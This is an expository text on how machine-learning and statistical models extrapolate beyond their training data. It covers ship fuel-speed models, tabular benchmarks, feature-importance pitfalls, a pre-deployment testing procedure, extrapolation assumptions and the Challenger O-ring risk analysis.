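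Kasahara and colleagues changed every ship's speed at sea by between −20% and +10%, kept distances the same, and recalculated all the inputs that depend on speed. In the engineering formula, engine power rises with the cube of speed, and the time needed to cover a given distance is inversely proportional to speed. By these two rules alone, sailing 10% slower cuts fuel use by 19% (1 − 0.9²). The benchmark was the response of the full formula, which also includes engine efficiency and auxiliary engines.

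The flexible models predicted almost no change in fuel use with speed, and some predicted that ships would burn less fuel if they sailed faster. The regression with freely estimated coefficients also underestimated the effect of speed. The hybrids' response to speed followed their engineering part, because the researchers had kept all speed-related inputs out of the machine learning part. The results for container ships showed the same pattern, but the responses were closer to the benchmark.

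To test whether the trees' extrapolation caused the flat response, the researchers replaced the reported fuel use with the formula's own output, which removed all measurement error, and retrained the flexible models. The linear models, which had the formula's value among their inputs, then reproduced the benchmark exactly. The tree models departed from it at the ends of the sweep, most clearly with gradient boosting, but much less than they had with the real data. Extrapolation therefore explains only part of the flat response.

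Simulated measurement errors did not explain the rest. Speed-independent errors of 15% in each ship's drag and engine values left the response at the benchmark. Errors linked to speed weakened the response noticeably only when the link was about four times as strong as observed behaviour suggests, and the resulting pattern did not match the real one.

The formula used as the benchmark may respond too steeply to speed. For both types of ship, the freely estimated coefficients differed significantly from those that reproduce the formula's response. When the researchers withheld the slowest or fastest quarter of the bulk carriers, models with a fixed cubic response predicted poorly in both cases, and the flexible models did considerably better. For container ships, models based on the formula did better. The withheld ships may differ from the others in more than speed, whereas the sweep changes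 the speed of the same ship. Neither test settles how bulk carriers would respond if they slowed down.

The choice of model can reverse a policy conclusion. Kasahara and colleagues estimated the costs and benefits of slowing bulk carriers by 5% or 10%, counting fuel, carbon dioxide and longer voyages. Slowing down produced a net benefit with the formula's response but a large loss with a flat response. Their regression with freely estimated coefficients, one of the most accurate on the 2021 totals, also predicted a loss.

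### What the coverage check found

The same study measured how far each test was from the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance on each model's own inputs. It found the distance within which 95% of training examples fall, then calculated the share of test cases beyond it. If the test data resemble the training data, that share should be about 5%.

| Test, bulk carriers unless stated | Flexible model's inputs | Inputs of the regression tied to the formula |
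|---|---|---|
| Largest quarter of ships withheld | 45% | 2% |
| Longest-distance quarter withheld | 13% | 86% |
| All speeds 20% lower | 10% | 11% |
| All speeds 10% higher | 5% | 22% |
| Bulk carriers, after training on container ships | 90% | not reported |
| Container ships, after training on bulk carriers | 100% | not reported |

The same ships can be close to one model's training data and far from another's, because models use different inputs. The check gave a clear warning about the unfamiliar type of ship but almost none about the speed sweep, where the flexible models' response was nearly flat. Most of their 27 inputs describe the ship or yearly totals that also depend on distance sailed, so a change in speed probably has little effect on the combined distance from the training data. For the withheld quarters, the size of the warning had little connection with the tree models' errors.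 Kasahara and colleagues therefore treat a large distance as a warning but do not treat a small one as evidence of safety.

The check also revealed an easily overlooked shift. The researchers had trained the models on yearly totals but wanted monthly estimates. A ship covers much less distance in a month than in a year, so a sizeable share of the monthly records fell outside the flexible models' training data.

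### Comparing models that fit equally well

Another test is to train several kinds of model that fit the data about equally well and compare their predictions where data are missing. Four models that passed exactly through the five points predicted 6, 16, 44 and 64 at x = 8.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *TabularMath*, using 114 tasks with known answers. They turned mathematics problems into small programs and ran each program on random inputs to calculate the outcomes. One program computes a final price from a list price, a discount and a tax rate, so $125 with 20% off and 8% tax gives $108. The models received only the table of inputs and outcomes.

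The test was run once with random rows held out and once with the 20% of rows with the highest outcomes held out. The table gives results for the 100 tasks based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 102 training rows each. An answer counts as exact if it is correct after rounding to a whole number. R² is negative when the predictions are worse than always predicting the average test outcome.

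| Method | Exact answers, random rows | Exact answers, highest outcomes | Median R², highest outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4.6% | 0.0% | −4.30 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| Quadratic regression | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (language model) | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 |
| PySR (search for a formula) | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |

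Cheng and colleagues say the tree ensembles failed because they cannot predict above the highest training outcome. As the two-drug example showed, this is strictly true only of forests, but boosted trees did no better here.

TabPFN, a prior-fitted network, followed the trend beyond the training outcomes without finding the rule. Its R² was high, but in 70 of the 100 tasks it predicted none of the highest outcomes exactly. It was about as accurate as quadratic regression on random rows, so a test on random rows would not have shown the large difference between them on the highest outcomes. Giving it sixteen times as many rows raised its share of exact answers by 22.5 percentage points on random rows but by only 0.4 points on the highest outcomes.

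The language model, which OpenAI released in 2025, usually got either all or none of the answers in a task right. It answered every highest-outcome row correctly in 32 tasks and none in 49, and its errors in those 49 were large. Checking a few answers would therefore usually show whether it had found the rule. It had slightly more information than the other methods, because its prompt contained the column names and an identifier for each task.

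These tasks suit methods that search for a formula, because a short noise-free program generated every outcome. But on 13 tasks from a harder mathematics competition, no method predicted more than about 18% of the highest outcomes exactly. The test also covers record outcomes more than unfamiliar inputs, since every main input was within its training range in 82% of the held-out rows.

Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, tested four **tabular foundation models**, large networks pretrained on many tables, on inputs beyond the training range. The models were TabPFN-3, TabICLv2, TabDPT and an earlier TabPFN trained further on real tables. Each was given 200 exact readings of a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring whose swings die down. The readings covered times from 0 to 2, and the models had to predict up to time 6.

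Within about half a period after the last reading, all four predictions had flattened to a constant near the weight's resting position, while boosted trees kept predicting the last observed value. In this example, returning to an average is a good long-term prediction because the real swings also die down, but it misses every swing before then.

TabICLv2's predicted distribution had wave-like bands beyond the data, which could suggest it had learned the rhythm. To check this, the researchers shifted the true curve in time by 201 different amounts and measured how well each version matched the prediction. The unshifted curve, which is the correct answer, ranked only 98th for TabICLv2 and 157th for TabPFN-3.

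This is a single example, but models also extrapolated poorly in a wider test on 316 physical equations. The test inputs came from a shell around the training region, up to twice as far from its centre. TabPFN-3 still had the best average rank, ahead of a carefully tuned Gaussian process, but the models increasingly failed in the same way, so the differences between them shrank. A model can therefore rank well in such a test and still make large errors.

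The choice of inputs can affect extrapolation as much as the choice of model. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, TabPFN's error when continuing a sine was 226% with x as the input and 0.1% with sin(x) and cos(x). TimesFM, a model pretrained on time series, continued the curve as a sine even when the data came from the sine's Taylor polynomial. Its error in that case was 9.5% against the sine and almost 100% against the polynomial.

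### Importance scores and response plots

Analysts often inspect a trained model before deployment with tools that query it in regions without training data. One is **permutation importance**, the shuffling measure that also sets the feature weights in the area of applicability. Another is the **partial-dependence plot**, which sets one feature to the same value in every example, averages the predictions and repeats this for other values. Both create combinations of feature values that may never occur.

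If half of the patients took only drug A and half took only drug B, shuffling the doses of drug A produces a dataset in which about a quarter of the patients took both. The measured importance of drug A then depends partly on the model's predictions for a combination that was not in the original data.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested the effect on simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had the same weight, so they were equally important. When all features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked them above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. Linear regression still ranked them correctly, because it continued the true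 relation into the empty regions. (A later version of the paper, with Zhou as a third author, also makes this argument.)

Larger samples removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong. The area of applicability can have the same problem because of its feature weights.

One remedy is to remove a feature, retrain the model and measure how much the error rises. This never tests the model on impossible inputs, but if two features carry the same information, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, restrict the shuffling instead. They convert each feature to a normal scale, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back. They prove that the new examples follow the same distribution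 as the real ones if the converted features are jointly normal (a Gaussian copula). The two-drug data do not meet this condition, because no joint normal distribution rules out patients who take both drugs.

A sweep test is a variant of a partial-dependence plot, so it can also create impossible inputs. Kasahara and colleagues reduced this risk by recalculating time at sea and every other input that depends on speed. If they had changed only the average speed, the model would have received inputs for ships that covered the same distance at a higher speed in the same number of hours.

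### A procedure before deployment

The steps below put these tests in an order that keeps the final test data untouched until the model is ready.

1. Collect or simulate the inputs the model will receive in use, in the same form, such as monthly instead of yearly totals. Compare them with the training inputs, using a nearest-neighbour check as well as the Mahalanobis distance. A small distance can still hide a missing combination or a feature that nobody recorded.
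2. Set aside the outermost data in the direction in which the model will have to extrapolate. If the data have no such edge, as when a forecast concerns a new country, set aside a whole group. The remaining data then cover less ground, so the models in the next steps will be somewhat worse than the final one.
3. Choose the model and its settings by its error on random folds and on a second strip at the edge of the remaining data. A withheld range tests only the distance withheld. Success at x = 4 after training on 0 to 3 is some evidence about x = 5 and very little about x = 8.
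4. Withhold each group in turn and look at the worst result as well as the average. A future group may differ in a way that none of the existing ones does, and three or four groups give only a rough idea of how much results vary.
5. Sweep each important input past its range, change the inputs that depend on it, and compare the response with theory. The comparison is only as good as the theory. Where no theory exists, a sweep can still expose absurd results, such as negative fuel use.
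6. Compare several families of model that did equally well in step 3 at the inputs from step 1. A wide spread means that the data do not settle the answer. A narrow spread may only reflect a shared inductive bias, as with the four foundation models that all flattened the oscillation.
7. Test the chosen model once on the data from step 2, then train it again on everything and set a limit beyond which it returns no prediction. If the result leads the analyst to change the model, those data have become part of the selection and no longer give an independent estimate. Even an untouched test says nothing about changes in the relation itself after deployment, so the analyst should keep comparing predictions with outcomes as they arrive.

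## Assumptions that can justify a prediction outside the data

The data fix the outcomes from x = 0 to x = 4 but leave the outcome at x = 8 open. Justifying a prediction at x = 8 also requires an assumption that connects that point with the observed range by ruling out some continuations of the curve. If the assumption is false, the prediction can be wrong even if it follows logically from the data and the assumption.

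Suppose an analyst assumes that the curve never rises or falls by more than 7 per unit, the largest change between neighbouring points. The outcome can then change by at most 28 between x = 4 and x = 8, so its value at x = 8 lies between −12 and 44. If the true curve is x², the value is 64, which is outside this interval. The slope of x² is already 8 at x = 4 and reaches 16 at x = 8, but the analyst cannot tell from the five points alone that the assumption is false.

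Pfister and Bühlmann sort such assumptions into three groups. An analyst can assume that a formula with a few parameters, such as a straight line, holds over the whole input space. A weaker assumption is that a property seen in the observed region, such as smoothness, monotonicity or periodicity, also holds outside it. The analyst can also rely on a known mechanism.

### Slopes that stay within their observed range

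Pfister and Bühlmann's own method carries over derivatives. In its simplest form, it assumes that the slope outside the support stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside it. For an input x to the right of the data, each supported input x₀ then gives an upper limit,

f(x₀) + (largest slope) · (x − x₀)

and a lower limit with the smallest slope in its place. The method keeps the tightest limit on each side.

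If someone measured the squares densely between 0 and 4, the slope in the data would range from 0 to 8. If the slope stays within that range up to x = 8, the value there lies between 16 and 48. This allows the curve that levels off but rules out the squares, which reach 64. The analyst can instead assume that the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, stays within its observed range. This derivative is 2 throughout the data, so the value at x = 8 must be 64, which rules out the levelling curve. The data are compatible with both assumptions.

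Pfister and Bühlmann prove that, as a single prediction, the midpoint of the two limits has the smallest worst-case squared error. For limits of 16 and 48, the midpoint is 32, which is wrong by at most 16 if the assumption holds. They also propose the width of the interval, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, as a score for extrapolation. Unlike a distance from the training data, this score does not depend on features that have no effect on the outcome within the data. This is useful when such a feature never matters, but it is a weakness if the feature starts to affect the outcome only beyond the observed range.

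In one of their illustrations, a straight line fitted two simulated data sets about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30, but extrapolated well only on the one with a linear relation. Intervals based on the slope assumption stayed narrow for that data set and widened for the curved one. In practice the analyst has to estimate the slopes from noisy data, which is much harder than estimating the curve.

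### Noise that reveals the curve beyond the edge

Scatter in the outcomes can contain information about the curve beyond the data. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, compare two ways in which noise η can enter a relation g:

- Y = g(X) + η, where the noise shifts the outcome
- Y = g(X + η), where the noise shifts the input before g applies

Suppose the dose a patient absorbs differs from the recorded dose by up to one unit. If the response is the square of the absorbed dose, readings at a recorded dose of 4 range from 9 to 25. If the response follows the same curve but levels off at 16, they range from 9 to 16. The scatter at a recorded dose of 4 therefore shows the curve up to a dose of 5. If the noise were instead added to the response, the readings would scatter around 16 in both cases.

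Shen and Meinshausen prove that the distribution of outcomes determines g up to the edge of the data plus the largest shift the noise causes. The theorem requires g to be curved and strictly increasing or decreasing, and the noise to be symmetric and independent of the input. Larger shifts let the method predict further from the data, but reaching x = 8 in the example would take shifts of four units. Predictions beyond the method's limit need another assumption that restricts g. If g rises by at most 20 per unit, ordinary regression leaves a range of 80 for the median at x = 8, and the method narrows it to 60 when the noise causes shifts of up to one unit.

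Ordinary regression cannot use the scatter, because it estimates only a mean or a median. **Engression** trains a neural network to generate random outcomes for each input by minimising

E|Y − Ŷ| − ½ E|Ŷ − Ŷ′|

where Ŷ and Ŷ′ are two independent generated outcomes for the same input. The first term pulls them towards the observed outcome and the second rewards spread. The sum is smallest when the generated distribution matches the real one.

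If the noise shifts the outcome, engression fits the wrong curve, but its error stays moderate. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, for a quadratic relation measured at two inputs, the estimate approaches the straight line through the two mean outcomes. For the points at x = 3 and x = 4, that line gives 44 at x = 8.

The method was tested on 59 prediction tasks from fields such as climate science and public health. Each model was trained on inputs on one side of a cut-off and predicted on the other, which gave 590 combinations. The networks' settings were chosen by cross-validation. The table shows how often each method's squared error was higher than the best method's.

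| Method | More than 10% above the best | More than twice the best |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 3% |
| Neural network, absolute error | 44% | 9% |
| Neural network, squared error | 56% | 25% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 11% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 28% |

Nearly all pairs of variables appear in both directions, with each variable predicting the other. The noise assumption cannot hold exactly in both directions, so the good results do not depend on the assumption being exactly true. However, the scores are relative, so even the best method may have predicted badly on some tasks. Linear regression often came second, which suggests that many of these relations were close to linear.

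### Regular tails

**Extreme value theory** deals with outcomes more extreme than any on record. It assumes that the values above a high threshold u approximately follow one family of distributions, the generalised Pareto:

P(Y ≤ y | Y > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + γ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale and γ determines how heavy the tail is. According to the review by Engelke and colleagues, a large majority of well-known distributions satisfy the assumption.

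Suppose a river's flow exceeds 100 cubic metres per second on 1% of days, and σ is 20. The level it exceeds on one day in 10,000 is then 160 if γ is −0.2, 192 if γ is 0 and 251 if γ is 0.2. The analyst has to estimate γ from only the days above the threshold. A record of 10,000 days contains about 100 of them, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.1, so the data may hardly distinguish a γ of 0 from one of −0.2 or 0.2.

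Extreme value theory assumes that future values come from the same process as the training data. It suits flood prediction, because a river will sooner or later produce a larger flood than any on record. It doesn't help predict the effect of a dose above 4 in an experiment that never tested one.

### Known mechanisms

Knowing the mechanism behind the data can narrow the possible predictions to a single value. If y is the distance a stone has fallen after x seconds, in units of 4.9 metres, the law of free fall gives y = 64 at x = 8. One exact reading is enough to determine the law's only unknown, the strength of gravity. But if the stone hits the ground after four seconds, y stays at 16. However well established the law is, the analyst still has to assume that it applies at x = 8.

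Partial knowledge of a mechanism gives some protection against errors outside the data, as with the hybrid flood models and the shipping models tied to an engineering formula. Pfister and Bühlmann point out that engineers can use a gravitational constant measured in a laboratory to calculate the energy needed for a rocket launch, but doctors cannot apply the results of a drug trial in adults to infants as safely, because they understand only part of the mechanism.

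### Smoothness across a phase transition

Phase transitions are a demanding test of smoothness assumptions, because the behaviour of the material changes abruptly. A magnet has no magnetisation above a critical temperature T_c and gains one below it. Yet the magnetisation m follows from a smooth quantity, the free energy, which in the simplest theory is

f(T, m) = a(T − T_c)m² + bm⁴

with a and b positive. The magnet settles where f is lowest. Above T_c that is at m = 0. Below T_c the first term is negative, and two minima appear on either side of zero. An analyst who fits this polynomial to data from above T_c can therefore predict the magnetisation below it.

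Wei and colleagues trained models on one side of each of five such transitions and tested them on the other. The table gives the mean absolute error divided by the standard deviation of the true values in the test region.

| System | Polynomial | Gaussian process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet (formula) | 7.8% | 5.5% | 28.8% |
| Mixture that separates when cooled (formula) | 2.4% | 0.0% | 36.5% |
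| Electron in a vibrating crystal (simulation) | 3.5% | 2.3% | 39.5% |
| Fluid heated from below (simulation) | 11.2% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| Superconductor (measurements) | 11.9% | 5.4% | 23.1% |

The neural network had the smallest error on the heated fluid. Under weak heating the fluid is still, and its scaled temperature profile does not depend on the heating. The network's tanh units level off outside the data, which happens to be correct in this case. Even so, its estimate of where convection starts was off by 10.8%, compared with 2 to 5% for the other methods.

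Wei and colleagues also calculate a limit on the error that requires no outcomes from the unseen phase. They choose a class of functions, such as polynomials up to some degree, and assume that the model's error belongs to it. Then they find the largest possible ratio between the mean squared error in the new region and in the training region. If the class consists of weighted sums of features φ, this ratio is the largest λ that solves

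Av = λBv

where A and B are the averages of φφᵀ over the new and the training region.

Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the new inputs evenly from 4 to 8. The mean squared error on the new inputs can be at most 1 times that on the training inputs if the error is a constant, about 14 times if it is a straight line, and about 254 times if it is a quadratic. So if the error is quadratic and its mean square is 0.01 on the training inputs, its mean square is at most about 2.54 on the new inputs. But if the true curve levels off after x = 4, the error is no longer a quadratic, and this bound is no longer guaranteed.

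Only the magnet met this condition exactly. The calculated limit still held for all five systems, and for several of them it grew as a power of the distance between the training region and the transition. The tests covered only continuous transitions, in which a smooth quantity connects the two phases.

### Whether only the right structure extrapolates

Rocha and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that a model generalises outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data.

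In the main experiment, the outcome was sin(x² + y²). The 1,200 training points lay in a quarter ring with radii from 1 to 2.2, and the queries had radii from 2.2 to 4. A program that searched through formulas built from a fixed list of operations recovered the function exactly. The function depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u increases by 2π (about 6.28), so a query with u = 8 has the same outcome as a training input with u = 1.72.

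The training data covered u from 1 to 4.84, and the queries ran from 4.84 to 16. Subtracting whole periods moves the intervals from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16 into the training range. These intervals contained 56.3% of the sampled queries, which Rocha and colleagues count as determined by the data.

An ensemble of six neural networks had an average error of 4.43 on the determined queries, although the outcome always lies between −1 and 1. The networks' disagreement was only about a quarter of their error, so it greatly understated how wrong they were. The determined queries were also farther from the nearest training example than the others (1.16 against 0.82 on average), and the networks disagreed more about them. A distance check or an ensemble would therefore have flagged the determined queries as more doubtful than the others, even though they were the answerable ones.

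The experiment shows that a query can be far from the training data and still be answerable. But the data determine the answers only if the function repeats, and they contain no repetition because they cover just 61% of one period. The search could find the pattern because its list of operations included the sine and the data had almost no noise. When the researchers removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula without warning, although the formula's remaining error was large enough to reveal the problem. The full formula answers every query, not only 56.3% of them, so how much the data determine depends on what the analyst is willing to assume.

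A model can fit its training data well without having the right structure. In the same experiment, networks with sine units had a training loss 6 to 116 times lower than a ReLU network's, but their error at the new radii exceeded 1, which is worse than always answering 0.

To make exact predictions at any distance from the data, a model must, almost by definition, compute the same function as the process. Useful predictions at moderate distances don't require this. The polynomials of Wei and colleagues had the wrong form for four of the five systems, but their errors on those four were only 2 to 12%.

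A partly correct assumption about structure helps only in the directions it covers. In another test, the outcome was 1/r², where r is the distance from the centre. Networks built to use only r kept an error of about 0.05 at new angles. At new distances, their error was 4.88, twice that of ordinary networks.

The main practical objection is that people rarely know the structure. Rocha and colleagues accept that someone had built the structure into the model in the successful cases, for example as a symmetry or a conservation law. Programs that search for formulas still miss a substantial share of the known equations in benchmark tests. Engelke and colleagues expect no single method to be best for all problems.

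### The Challenger launch

An analyst without a credible assumption can decline to predict, but someone may still have to act. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers discussed whether the space shuttle Challenger could launch the next morning, when the forecast temperature was 31 °F (−1 °C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53 °F (12 °C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended not launching below 53 °F. The company's managers withdrew the recommendation, partly because they considered the temperature data inconclusive. Hot gas escaped through a joint during the launch, and all seven crew members died.

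Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, examined the 23 earlier launches with data on the seals. The discussion that evening had focused on the seven flights with heat damage to the seals, which had launched at 53 to 75 °F and showed no clear trend with temperature. The 16 flights without damage had all launched at 66 °F or above. The seals were damaged on all four flights below 65 °F but on only three of the 19 warmer ones.

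The paper fitted a logistic regression to the probability p that a seal suffers damage at a temperature of T degrees Fahrenheit:

log(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156·T

At 31 °F the formula gives 82%, or about five of the six seals. The estimated probability of a catastrophic failure was at least 13% at that temperature, compared with about 2% at 60 °F. The three statisticians calculated these figures after the accident, and the 31 °F estimates extend the formula 22 degrees below the coldest previous launch.

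Deciding whether to launch did not require such precise numbers. Cold makes rubber stiffer, so it was reasonable to assume that the risk does not fall as the temperature drops. Under that assumption alone, the risk at 31 °F was at least as high as at 53 °F, where seals had been damaged. The managers made no numerical forecast for 31 °F, but launching was defensible only if the risk there was similar to that of the warmer flights, and assuming so is also an extrapolation. The engineers' limit of 53 °F avoided that assumption but would have delayed the launch.
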